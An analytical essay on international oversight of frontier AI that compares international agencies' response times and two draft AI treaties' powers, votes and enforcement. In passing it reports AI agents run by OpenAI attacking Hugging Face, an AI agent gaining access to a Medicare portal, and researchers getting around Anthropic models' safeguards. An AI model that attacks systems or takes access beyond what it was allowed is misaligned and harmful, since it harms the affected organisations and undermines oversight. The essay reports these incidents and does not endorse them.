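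These multiples describe a trend across successive models, so a model that a council is waiting to discuss does not become 1.7 times as capable in the meantime, although its users may learn to get more out of it. A horizon that is 1.7 times as long also does not mean 1.7 times the danger, because it is measured mostly on programming tasks. The British figure of 4.2 months is for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. METR, whose tests supply the data, considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so the recent part of the trend is partly extrapolation. The growth matters most when the accused developer is still training, because it could use the wait to finish a more capable model.

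### Emergency meetings

A council can meet before its next regular meeting is due. Under the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, the chairman, the Director General or any single member of the Board can call a meeting. Governors normally get at least 72 hours' notice, which the chairman can waive in exceptional circumstances. The OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Executive Council* (1997) are similar, and they also let any party to the convention call a meeting about another party's possible non-compliance, even if it has no seat on the Council. If governments met after three days instead of 46, AI time horizons would grow by less than 2 per cent before the meeting.

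The OPCW can move faster still when one state demands a challenge inspection, a short-notice search of another state's territory. The Council must then meet within 12 hours, and it can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members, 31 of 41, vote against it. The inspection therefore goes ahead if members cannot agree or most prefer not to take sides, which is a better way to deal with slow diplomacy than holding frequent meetings.

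In the convention's first quarter-century, though, no state asked for a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that such inspections go unused when a great power backs the suspected violator, so they propose that unusual patterns of computing should automatically trigger an AI inspection. This would shorten the period before anyone makes an accusation, which may be much longer than the wait for a council meeting.

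ICAO's council has also shown that it can meet quickly. ICAO's *Council Sessions* lists 19 regular sessions and only one extraordinary one, but the council can also add a meeting to a session already under way. It did so in May 2021, four days after Belarus diverted a Ryanair flight. Delegates can attend all of the council's meetings in late 2026 remotely. They would still need instructions from their governments, and a government may not have a position on a suspicious training run three days after hearing of it.

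A rule used by both the IAEA and the OPCW could make a quick vote risky. Once either council rejects a proposal, it cannot reconsider it for four months unless two-thirds agree. If an AI agency had the same rule, a government that forced an early vote on a violation and narrowly lost could have to wait while the length of tasks AI can complete doubled. It would probably hold the motion back until it was sure of winning.

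### Learning, investigating and deciding

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's coverage that month.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The attack | 0–2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it | 5 |
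| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its own agents were probably responsible | 9 |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, publish independent reports | 46 |

A council called on the first day with 72 hours' notice would have met on 14 July, after the attack was over. A council called as soon as Hugging Face disclosed the attack would have met on about 19 July, the day before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents. Governments could have asked for information but would have had little to decide. The independent reports appeared after 46 days, which is also the average wait for the next meeting of a council that meets quarterly.

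In another case that summer, an AI agent gained access on 18 June to a portal for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, and nobody told the US government until 10 September, 84 days later. If the agency had heard on the same day as the government, a council that met quarterly would have taken up the case an average of 130 days after the event. An emergency meeting on three days' notice would have cut that delay to 87 days. A duty to report such events within three days would have cut it to 49 days, even without an emergency meeting.

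A case can stall because nobody has learned of the event, because investigators have not established the facts, or because the council has not decided. More frequent meetings help only with the last. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a monitoring network that uses data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use to detect violations sooner. International inspectorates already rely on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. The network could well detect a very large training run, but an intrusion like the Medicare one probably needs too little computing to stand out, so the agency would have to depend on the developer or the victim to report it.

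ICAO took much longer to establish the facts than to call a meeting. On 23 May 2021, air traffic controllers in Belarus told the crew of a Ryanair flight from Athens to Vilnius that there was a bomb threat. The plane landed in Minsk, where police arrested a journalist on board. ICAO announced on 27 May that its council had ordered an investigation (ICAO, 2021), and it set the next meeting for 7 June (ICAO, 2021). By 25 October, governments were still hearing an oral progress report, according to ICAO's *Summary of Decisions* (2021). They discussed the findings on 31 January 2022, 253 days after the diversion, and were concerned about gaps in the information from Belarus (ICAO, 2022). The council condemned Belarus that July, after investigators had obtained evidence from a controller who had left the country. Monthly meetings would have made little difference, because the investigation was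 waiting for a witness.

A national government can act much faster if it is willing to skip the investigation. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline in June. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. About a day later, on 12 June, the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, after 18 days.

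It is still unclear whether anyone outside Amazon had checked the claim. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the danger, and a customer sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers. The Pentagon had also been quarrelling publicly with the company since March, so some people could see the order as revenge. Without relying on that theory, Rasser argues that even a sound technical case needs a trusted process, and he wants a security review agency with emergency powers and protections against capture. An international secretariat that stopped a model within a day, on one company's word about a competitor, would face the same suspicions from a government, which could resist much more effectively than a company.

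### Iran and the IAEA's Board

In its dispute with Iran, the IAEA took 15 months to establish the main facts after the secret sites were revealed, which suggests that infrequent meetings were not the main cause of delay. An Iranian opposition group revealed in August 2002 that Iran was secretly building nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's Director General, visited Natanz in February 2003, and in June he told the Board that Iran had failed to report nuclear material and what it had done with it. His much fuller report in November 2003 covered enrichment work that Iran had concealed for 18 years.

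The Board then took another 22 months to make a formal finding of non-compliance. Its resolution of 26 November 2003 deplored Iran's failures and breaches but did not make that finding, largely because Britain, France and Germany had just persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and hoped to preserve the deal. The Board met five times a year, so it had about seven more regular meetings at which it could have made the finding before it did so on 24 September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions. Even then it delayed the report to the Security Council, which it voted to send on 4 February 2006, by 27 to 3 with 5 abstentions.

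The governors could meet quickly when they wanted to. When Iran restarted uranium conversion on 8 August 2005, they held a special meeting the next day. They also held the February 2006 vote at a special meeting. About 42 months passed from revelation to referral, while the longest gap between the Board's scheduled meetings is about three and a half months.

This history does offer some support for a stronger secretariat. ElBaradei's staff had the main facts in November 2003, and if they had also had the power to determine a breach, Iran's case could have reached the Security Council in early 2004. It is hard to say whether that would have been better. Iran kept to the suspension, with interruptions, until August 2005, and might have abandoned it much earlier after a referral. When the referral came, Iran stopped allowing the additional inspections it had accepted in 2003. The governments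 that delayed were using the finding as leverage in negotiations. Criticism of how they bargained is about politics, and would apply equally to a technology that never changed.

The Board's next finding against Iran came nearly 20 years later. On 21 November 2024 the governors asked Rafael Grossi, the Director General, for a comprehensive report by the spring on Iran's undeclared nuclear material and activities. He sent it 191 days later, on 31 May 2025. The Board found Iran in non-compliance 12 days after that, on 12 June, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Part of the wait for the report was probably diplomatic, since the governments had chosen the deadline and were using the coming report to put pressure on Iran. But the agency had been asking about the same undeclared sites for years, and Iran's refusal to give credible answers caused far more of the delay than the Board's meeting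 schedule.

Israel attacked Iran the next day, 13 June. Iranian officials accused the agency of supplying the pretext. Grossi answered that his inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb, and that the decision to attack was political and had nothing to do with his report. Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, said he had ordered preparations in November 2024, so the finding probably did not cause the attack, although it may have made the attack easier to defend in public. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency after the war, and the inspectors left in early July.

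A finding normally gives the accused state a chance to put things right, but Iran had less than a day after the finding before the bombing began. If an AI secretariat announced a breach on its own authority, a hostile government could likewise cite it as a reason to attack a data centre. Iranian officials blamed Grossi and his staff even though nineteen governments had voted for the finding. If an AI agency's staff acted without a vote, they would bear the blame alone and might lose access to the country when they most needed it.

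### The World Health Organization in January 2020

The World Health Organization (WHO) has already tried something close to what supporters of a strong AI secretariat want. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, its Director-General decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". The Director-General must consult an expert committee but does not have to follow its advice, and states do not vote.

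On 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China picked up a notice from Wuhan health officials about pneumonia cases. Thailand confirmed the first case outside China on 13 January. The WHO's expert committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree, and Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the Director-General, did not declare an emergency. He met President Xi Jinping in Beijing on 28 January. Two days later the committee met again and supported a declaration, which he made that day, 30 days after the Wuhan notice and eight days after the committee first met.

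The WHO waited partly because it lacked information. In recordings that the Associated Press published in June 2020, WHO officials complained privately that China was giving them important data only minutes before broadcasting it on state television. The WHO could not enter Wuhan without China's consent, and an open dispute with the Chinese government might have left it with even less information. An AI secretariat would be in a similar position if only the company or country under suspicion had complete records of a training run.

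The experts were also cautious because they could recommend only a global alarm or none at all. According to the WHO's statement of 23 January, several committee members thought it too early to declare an emergency because the choice was restrictive and binary. If a milder alert had been available, the committee might well have agreed on one a week earlier.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the WHO's handling of the outbreak, concluded in *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021) that Tedros could have declared the emergency by 22 January. It was much harsher about what followed the declaration, calling February 2020 a lost month in which many governments waited to see what would happen. A bolder Director-General might have saved eight valuable days, but governments then wasted more than three times as many.

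Tedros did act alone later, in July 2022, when he declared an emergency over mpox, a viral disease then spreading through many countries. Nine members of his committee opposed the declaration and six supported it. A council that needed a majority would presumably have waited. Letting an official act without a vote can therefore save time, but only if the official is willing to defy advisers and, in a harder case, a powerful government.

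### Temporary orders and final findings

Speed matters most when a decision can still prevent something. An agency that learns of a forbidden training run in progress has a few weeks to stop it, and once the developer releases the model's files publicly, nobody can recall every copy. Logs can disappear within minutes. In such cases, the staff could be allowed to impose an interim measure, a temporary order that takes effect before the final decision and lapses unless the council confirms it.

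An interim measure also needs much less evidence than a verdict. Suppose that letting a dangerous run continue does ten times as much harm each day as stopping a harmless one. If p is the probability that the run is dangerous, stopping it is worthwhile when

10 × p > 1 × (1 − p),

which is true whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A suspicion that is probably wrong can therefore justify a pause. Nobody would accept a declaration that a state had broken a treaty on a 9 per cent chance that it had. The ratio of ten to one is itself a judgement about risk, and governments could write it into the treaty so that the staff were not inventing it during a crisis.

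The agency can also choose measures that barely interfere with the accused operator's work. For example, the staff could order it to preserve its logs, even on weak evidence. Pausing a run is more expensive because thousands of chips stand idle or have to switch to other work. Taking a model away from its users, as happened with Fable 5, also harms people who have nothing to do with the dispute. A sensible treaty would probably let the staff order evidence preserved on their own authority but require governments to quickly confirm anything that interrupts a public service.

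The length of the order is harder to settle. Governments can meet within three days, which favours a short one, but they may know little more by then than the staff did, and the Ryanair investigation took eight months. Draft AI treaties contain an emergency power that lasts 30 days, and the WHO's temporary recommendations, which are not binding, expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them. Thirty days is 4 to 16 per cent of the 6-to-24-month cycle on which AI capabilities change, so a developer could lose its lead over a competitor even under a temporary order, and the agency could not give back the lost time if the order turned out to be wrong.

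The council's voting rule can then determine who bears the risk of deadlock. Suppose the staff's order stood for 30 days unless three-quarters of the council voted to lift it, the same share needed to block an OPCW challenge inspection. After 30 days it would lapse unless a majority voted to extend it. A divided council would then leave the order in place for the first month, but could not keep the developer under suspicion indefinitely. To restart the run early, the accused state's allies would have to vote for it publicly, which is more awkward to defend than abstaining.

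The argument for letting the staff also make final findings is that quick verdicts deter violations. If a developer expects a verdict only after two or three years, it may decide to break the rules, profit from the model and let its government argue about it later. This is a serious objection to leaving everything to a council like the IAEA's Board in 2003. But an interim measure takes away much of the profit while the case is open, so the final finding can wait until evidence has been gathered and the accused has had a chance to answer it. A mistaken finding of breach can do more harm than a mistaken pause, which ends after 30 days, because the finding can set off sanctions or worse and the staff may have no practical way to withdraw it.

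Temporary orders can also become permanent by habit. In November 2016 the OPCW's Council decided to put Syria's chemical weapons on the agenda of every session until it determined that they were gone. The item was still there in March 2026, and the Director-General had reported on it nearly every month. An AI case could also last for years, with the staff extending a pause every 30 days because nobody had proved the model safe. Tests cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, so the developer might never satisfy the staff. A limit of one extension without new evidence would force the agency either to bring the case to the council or to let the run continue.

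## How draft AI treaties divide power between staff and states

Two published drafts would let the head of an AI agency act first and ask governments afterwards. The first, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everybody. The second, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), came out that November from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded and that has Soares as its president. It keeps most of the first draft's wording, so the differences are probably deliberate. No government has taken up either draft, and both teams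 describe their numbers as guesses.

Both drafts define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and try to prevent its development by limiting computing power. They ban training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of existing models above 10^23 operations. Developers must report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations in advance, and smaller runs are unrestricted. A run of 10^22 operations takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. Larger groups of chips would have to be kept at declared, monitored sites.

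The drafters would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but they concede that nobody can reliably predict this before training. Counting operations also avoids most arguments about test scores, so whether a training run went over the limit is one of the easier technical questions to leave to staff.

### Fifteen votes or two vetoes

The book's treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference of all members, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat, a layout borrowed from the OPCW. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold five of the council's 15 seats, and the conference elects states to the other ten for two-year terms. Every member has one vote, and none has a veto.

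The MIRI agreement has no conference. Its council starts with only the United States and China, which may admit others. The council decides by consensus, and each member can also veto decisions by the secretariat, which the draft calls the Coalition Technical Body.

| Decision | Book's treaty | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Change a compute limit | Director-General proposes, council approves by majority | Technical body decides, either government can veto |
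| Change a limit in an emergency | Director-General alone, for 30 days | Director-General alone, for 30 days, though a veto may apply sooner |
| Let a reported training run start | The agency; 30 days of silence counts as approval | An American and a Chinese inspector, both in writing |
| Pause a run | "The ISIA", without naming the organ | Technical body, either government can veto |
| Approve a challenge inspection | Council, by majority | Council, by consensus |
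| Declare a breach | Council, by majority | Council, by consensus |
| Appoint or recall the Director-General | Council, by two-thirds | Council, by consensus |

The book's treaty is unclear about how many votes make a majority. Under Article III, two-thirds of the 15-member council is a quorum, and a change passes if most members "present and voting" support it. If ten delegates attend, six votes are enough. The drafters followed the IAEA Board's rules, which don't count abstentions, so if four of the ten abstained, a vote of four to two would also pass. But the notes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describe approval by a simple majority of the council's members, which would be eight, and the article on challenge inspections also refers to a majority of the council. A government that lost by six votes to four would raise this discrepancy.

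Dismissing the Director-General requires ten votes if all 15 members take part, so the ten elected members could appoint or remove a Director-General against the wishes of all five permanent members. Under the MIRI agreement, either the United States or China can block any candidate, but each can also protect a Director-General whom the other wants to dismiss, because a recall needs both. The Director-General therefore has some independence until the four-year term ends, when reappointment again requires both. The article names no deputy, so it is unclear who would hold the emergency power if the two countries could not agree on a successor.

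The drafters say they followed the Chemical Weapons Convention on challenge inspections, but they reversed its voting rule. An OPCW inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it, which on a council of 15 would take 12 votes. The book's treaty requires a majority of the council to approve an inspection, and the MIRI agreement requires every member to approve it. This is an odd choice for texts that put so much weight on speed, because a deadlocked council would block an inspection that the OPCW's rule would allow. Under both drafts, the state must give access within 24 hours of the council's approval. The inspected state and the requesting state must both accept the inspectors, who are chosen from lists prepared in advance.

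The rules for starting a training run show most clearly how far MIRI's team moved away from relying on international staff. Under the book's treaty, the agency examines the code and may inspect the data. If it doesn't respond within 30 days, the run may begin. It can extend the review as often as it likes, although a state may appeal to the Director-General or the council against excessive delay. Under the MIRI agreement, a run can't begin unless inspectors representing the United States and China are physically present and approve it in writing, and either can refuse. The technical body keeps the list of permitted training techniques, but national inspectors check the code against it.

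Both drafts also give the staff a role in granting exceptions, for example to a medical project or a self-driving car company that might want to train above 10^24 operations. In the MIRI agreement, the technical body can allow this, subject to a veto. In the book's treaty, the Director-General must consider the activity safe and two-thirds of the council must agree. Raising the limit for everyone would need only a simple majority, so it would be easier to relax the rule for all developers than to exempt one project.

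### A lower limit on day 0

The emergency power exists because developers can train a more capable model with the same amount of computing each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three a year. Some advances come all at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the requirement by a factor of about 7.2.

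Suppose that researchers find another improvement of that size, and the Director-General decides on day 0 to lower the limit to match:

10^24 ÷ 7.2 ≈ 1.4 × 10^23 operations.

Where "inaction poses a security risk", both drafts let the Director-General immediately change the training limits, the size at which chip clusters need monitoring, or the boundaries of forbidden research.

Now suppose that a company is halfway through a reported run of 5 × 10^23 operations. It has 1,000 chips, each performing 5 × 10^14 operations a second, so the full run takes

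5 × 10^23 ÷ (1,000 × 5 × 10^14) = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days.

The run becomes illegal that afternoon. Article IV of both drafts requires a government that discovers a run above the limit to report and halt it, with no exception for runs already under way. The company has six days of work left and faces a halt of at least 30 days, unless the council, or possibly a veto, ends the halt sooner.

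#### Under the book's treaty

The new, lower limit lapses after day 30 unless the council approves it. Delegates look for consensus for 24 hours and then vote. Six votes can make the limit permanent if ten delegates are present, but eight are needed if all 15 are present and voting.

Opponents of an emergency change can do better by boycotting the vote than by voting against it. If nine members support the new limit and six oppose it, the six lose the vote. But if the six stay away, only nine delegates attend, one short of a quorum, and the change expires automatically. Letting the change stand until the council holds a vote would remove this incentive, although the Director-General would then gain from a boycott instead.

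#### Under the MIRI agreement

The lower limit stays in force after day 30 only if both governments approve it. If the United States supports it and China does nothing, the old limit returns, without China having to cast a veto or explain itself.

The draft is less clear about whether either government can stop the change before day 30. One clause of Article III gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions and sets no waiting period. Another keeps emergency changes in force for 30 days and mentions the veto only in connection with what happens afterwards. Lawyers often let a specific rule prevail over a general one, which would protect the new limit for the full 30 days. But in their notes, Scher and colleagues praise the technical body's rapid decisions and add that these must survive a veto by any council member, which suggests that a veto could take effect sooner.

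The text does not specify whether the veto applies from day 0 or only after day 30. If it applies only after day 30, an international official can stop the largest training runs in both countries for a month. If it applies from day 0, the halt lasts only until either government objects, which could be the same day.

#### After day 30

If the old limit returns, the company may still be unable to restart. Under both drafts, a run halted for exceeding the limit can resume only with approval from the agency or, in MIRI's text, the technical body. Neither draft specifies whether approval is still required once the run is back under the limit, so a cautious official could insist on it.

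Neither draft forbids the Director-General from reissuing the same emergency change on day 31. Under the book's treaty, the council could respond with a two-thirds vote to dismiss the Director-General. Under the MIRI agreement, a single government could veto the repeated change, either immediately or after another month, depending on how one reads the veto.

### Orders with no expiry date

The 30-day limit applies to rule changes, not to orders to stop a particular run. If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency can pause the run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. The book's treaty does not specify which part of the agency holds this power, but it is probably the secretariat because its staff do the monitoring. MIRI's team explicitly assigned the power to the technical body.

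This provision brings back the difficulty that the compute limits were supposed to avoid. Neither draft has a test for what counts as worrisome, so the staff would have to judge a model from evaluations like the one that gave METR three different answers for GPT-5.6 Sol. The staff would also decide when to lift the pause, with no deadline.

Staff have a similar power over chips. If the agency decides that its methods cannot show what a group of chips is doing, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors then check that they stay off. This order has no deadline either.

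A Director-General who lost the vote on day 30 could therefore get much the same result by pausing every run above 1.4 × 10^23 operations, if monitoring had found something troubling. The book's council could object through its general oversight of the secretariat, but the treaty has no procedure for appealing a pause. The time limit seems to be in the wrong place, because a general rule expires after a month without the council's approval, while an order against one developer can stand indefinitely, even though it looks much more like a finding that someone broke the rules.

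### Why a technical body, and why a veto

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a body that can decide quickly and has a broad mandate. It says technical experts may not trust geopolitical actors to settle hard technical questions or to keep up with the field. It also acknowledges that world leaders may hesitate to hand over so much power, and that governments might doubt the agency's independence from its strongest members.

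Their notes then describe a more modest version, in which states could centralise only what they must, such as setting the limits, and make their own arrangements for verification and enforcement. They could also begin with just the United States and China. The MIRI agreement, published two months later, takes almost exactly this approach.

Scher and colleagues give three main reasons for the change. The United States and China lead in AI, so no agreement can work without them, and the voting rules should reflect that. A council with fewer members can revise the rules faster. The two governments also do not trust each other, or anyone else, enough to rely on an international inspectorate, so each would want to verify compliance through its own intelligence services. Article X requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to both governments unfiltered.

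The argument about speed holds only while the council stays small. If each member has an independent 10 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, two members agree 81 per cent of the time, five members 59 per cent and fifteen members 21 per cent. Allies tend to object together, so real objections are not independent, but a 15-member council with vetoes would clearly struggle to agree. The book's drafters gave up the veto, which let them include many states, while MIRI's team could keep it because they left out almost every state.

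MIRI's team also argue that consensus makes the agreement resilient, because states can't relax the limits in a passing political mood. Consensus does protect the number in the text, but a fixed number allows more capable models as algorithms improve. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year and the council could not agree to lower the limit, after three years a legal run of 10^24 operations would produce a model that had once needed 27 times as much. The agreement also restricts research into better algorithms, so progress should be slower than that. But the emergency power is meant for cases where those restrictions fail, and there a veto protects the developers who benefit from the outdated limit.

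The majority rule has a weakness too, because eight governments with no advanced AI industry could permanently lower the limit for countries that have one. The book's draft treaty was written for a world in which most leaders already see superintelligence as a common threat, where the outvoted countries might accept the result. MIRI's voting rules require less agreement about the danger, so it is easier to imagine two rivals signing them.

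### From a complaint to an airstrike

Article XI of both drafts sets out the same procedure for deciding whether a state has broken the treaty. A state raises its concern with the other state and informs the Director-General and the council. The accused government must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. A complainant that is not satisfied with the explanation can take the matter to the council, which may ask the staff to gather documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. The council then decides whether there was a violation. It can demand extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend force. Under the MIRI agreement, these decisions require consensus, so either founding member could block a verdict against itself.

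Only a state can start this procedure, but under the book's treaty the staff can do a good deal to prompt one to act. The agency keeps information about reported training runs confidential unless "it determines that the declared training violates the Treaty", and it must then give every member enough information to judge for itself. IAEA staff report to the Board, but this agency would send its evidence to all member governments at once, and any of them could bring the case. MIRI's team dropped this provision. Under their agreement, only the United States and China are sure to receive the evidence, and other members would probably have to rely on those two countries.

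The Director-General has another way around a reluctant council. Article XIII of both drafts lets the agency publish detailed information if the Director-General thinks this may be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. A veto may be of little use afterwards, since the information would already be public.

The council's verdict matters less than Article XI suggests, because Article XII lets states act without one. If there is "credible evidence" that somebody is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the rules, any member may take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. These actions must be necessary and proportionate, and should be a last resort. Except in emergencies, states should first try sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The state taking action publishes its aims, and the other members promise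 not to retaliate. The council reviews the action afterwards.

A definition in Article II makes the threshold for this lower than it looks. Both drafts presume that any unauthorised development above the training limits is aimed at superintelligence, so an attacker would not have to prove what the developer intended. The attacker would mainly need credible evidence that a run exceeded 10^24 operations, and the most credible evidence would often be a report by the agency's staff.

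In the day 0 example, this could make a change of limit a reason for war. A country that let its company finish the remaining six days of training would exceed the emergency limit, and Article II would treat it as having the forbidden aim. Another state could then claim the right to bomb the data centre during the 30 days in which no council had approved the limit. The proportionality requirement ought to rule out an attack over a training run that was legal a week earlier, but the attacker would be the first to judge whether it did. When Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, it could at least point to a finding that 19 governments had voted for, whereas these drafts would let a state rely on a limit issued by one official.

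Both teams defend stating the threat openly because they believe that it deters violations and that written conditions make abuse less likely than silence would. They hope the short deadlines in Article XI will persuade states to wait for a ruling, and they concede that no treaty can stop a government from doing what it thinks its security requires. These are fair points about how a panicked superpower might act. But a treaty need not approve an attack in advance, and the drafters could have made the promise not to retaliate depend on a prior vote by the council. Under the book's rules, that vote could take place about a week after a complaint.

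The staff also have a say in when an attack ends. Under the book's treaty, a state must stop attacking once the agency certifies that the forbidden activity has ceased. MIRI's text requires certification by "the coalition", which might mean the technical body or the council. If it means the council, an attacker with a seat there could withhold its consent and keep attacking.

### Proposals without a world inspectorate

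Robert Trager and co-authors proposed an International AI Organization in 2023 that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of companies or models. The organisation would judge whether a country's own regulation of AI meets an international standard. Other states would then use their trade laws to refuse imports whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries.

The staff's scientific work would be less demanding under this arrangement, since they would not have to measure every training run. But a regulator's independence and strictness are harder to put a number on than a training run of 10^24 operations, and the accused government could more easily call the staff's judgment political. The consequence is also milder than anything in Article XII. A country refused certification can lose a great deal of trade, but other countries do not gain permission to attack it.

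*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that states can constrain frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audit. Independent auditors could take over some of the measurement from an agency's staff, and might reassure a government that suspects the staff of bias. Someone would still have to decide what to do when an auditor reported a violation.

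### What the staff get at each stage

In the book's treaty, the agency's staff do almost all the measurement. They choose the verification methods, install cameras, rerun a developer's declared work to check the declaration, and test models in the agency's own facilities. In the MIRI team's treaty, the secretariat sets the standards and coordinates, while governments supply many of the inspectors and the two leading powers run their own verification alongside. The agency would then produce one of three sets of measurements, and Washington and Beijing would probably each give more weight to their own.

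The staff gain the most power in reaching the technical conclusion. IAEA inspectors apply criteria that states have agreed on. Under both drafts, the secretariat could also rewrite the criterion for a month, and its research division would decide which research is banned. That division includes a representative from each member state, so governments would have people working inside the secretariat as well as overseeing it. MIRI's version limits these powers through the veto, and the book's version does so mostly through the council's majority.

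Although the drafters thought AI moved too fast for diplomats to set the limits, they still left states to decide who had violated them, as the nuclear and chemical treaties do. Even the book's drafters, who openly doubt that politicians can handle the technical questions, gave that decision to a council.

The drafts differ most from the older treaties in the consequences they allow. The staff can halt a training run or switch off a data centre, and individual states can use force, before anyone has established a violation. A government deciding whether to sign would have reason to worry more about what the Director-General can order, and what its rivals can do, before the council votes on a breach than about the vote itself.

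## Sovereignty and legitimacy when experts name a violator

The two AI drafts let governments decide who has broken the rules, but allow the agency's staff to publish evidence about what a country's developers have done. OPCW members gave their staff a similar power in June 2018, when they voted to have the staff identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Governments disputed that decision for years, so it is probably the closest existing test of the objections based on sovereignty and legitimacy.

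### What a state agrees to when it signs

A government that accepts its treaty obligations can still object on grounds of sovereignty that it agreed to a rule, not to every later judgment officials make under it. Suppose a state has ratified a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. If the staff find a run of 3 × 10^24 in the logs, the state has little to complain about, because anyone who read the same logs would get the same answer. The state has a stronger objection if the staff pause a run for showing "worrisome" capabilities, because it agreed only to the word and the staff decided afterwards what it meant.

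The usual reply is that the state agreed to the procedure as well as the rules, just as a football club that joins a league accepts the referee's decisions, including bad ones. This is a good reply when the treaty names the expert staff as the judge and describes their job. It is much weaker when a rule is so vague that the staff are in effect writing it, or when other member states vote to give the staff new powers after the state has joined.

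American legal scholars have argued about this for decades. Hathaway (2008) describes a group of critics, sometimes called the New Sovereigntists, who complain that international law gives foreign states and international organisations too much power at the expense of domestic lawmakers. They object most strongly to treaties that let an international body take decisions. Alter (2008), in *Delegating to International Courts*, accepts that a state loses some sovereignty whenever it grants such authority, but argues that the size of the loss depends mostly on whom the body will judge.

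Alter distinguishes two kinds of delegation. In other-binding delegation, a state lets a court apply the law to somebody else, such as a business, a citizen or one of its own administrative agencies. In self-binding delegation, the state lets the court rule on whether its own government or legislature has broken the law. States give up far more sovereignty in the second kind, since the defendant will nearly always be the state. Alter counted 33,057 decisions, opinions and rulings by 20 international courts, three-quarters of them issued since 1990. Relatively few were controversial, she argues, because most of the new work was other-binding. Problems arise when a court turns an other-binding role into a self-binding one.

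Alter's distinction, which she drew for judges, also helps with an AI agency, whose staff would mostly examine companies. A finding that a company trained a model above the limit is close to the other-binding kind, because governments would be using the agency to police businesses that they find hard to police alone. A finding that a government knew about the run and let it continue is self-binding. States might therefore let the staff publish findings against companies on their own authority and leave findings against governments to the council. The line would be much harder to draw for a military laboratory, or for a company that its government treats as a national asset, since accusing the company would in effect mean accusing the state.

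### Where a right to decide could come from

Consent is only one possible source of legitimacy. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which a body gains when the people it governs have a say in its decisions, from output legitimacy, which it gains by solving their problems. An AI secretariat would have weak input legitimacy because nobody elects it. Its supporters would have to rely on output legitimacy, which would be hard to demonstrate because prevented disasters are difficult to count.

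Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane set a more demanding standard in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They think the continuing consent of democratic states is necessary but not enough, partly because many governments do not represent their people. An institution should also avoid serious injustice, do better than the feasible alternatives and follow its stated procedures and aims. It must release enough reliable information for outsiders to check that it does. A secretariat could meet most of this standard without putting its conclusions to a vote, but not if it kept its reasoning secret.

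An inspector's training is a good reason to believe a measurement, but it does not by itself give the inspector a right to declare a government guilty. As the philosopher David Estlund asks in *Democratic Authority* (2008), "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" States can still agree to give experts that right because of their expertise, just as two companies in a dispute might agree in advance to be bound by an engineer's decision. The right then comes from the agreement rather than from the expertise itself.

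### How the OPCW's staff came to name attackers

In 2015 the Security Council created a Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the United Nations and the OPCW ran until November 2017, to identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. According to the OPCW's June 2018 decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, the investigators held Syrian government forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for the use of sarin, a nerve agent, at Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. They blamed Islamic State for two other attacks. Russia, which was fighting on the Syrian government's side, then vetoed the renewal of the mechanism's mandate, as The Trench recounts. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission could still establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but its mandate did not include identifying who.

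Britain and its allies called a special session of the Conference, where every member has a vote and none has a veto. In paragraph 10 of the resulting decision, the Conference told the Secretariat to identify the perpetrators in Syria by reporting "all information potentially relevant to the origin of those chemical weapons". For attacks elsewhere, the Director-General can help identify the perpetrators only if the country where the attack took place asks.

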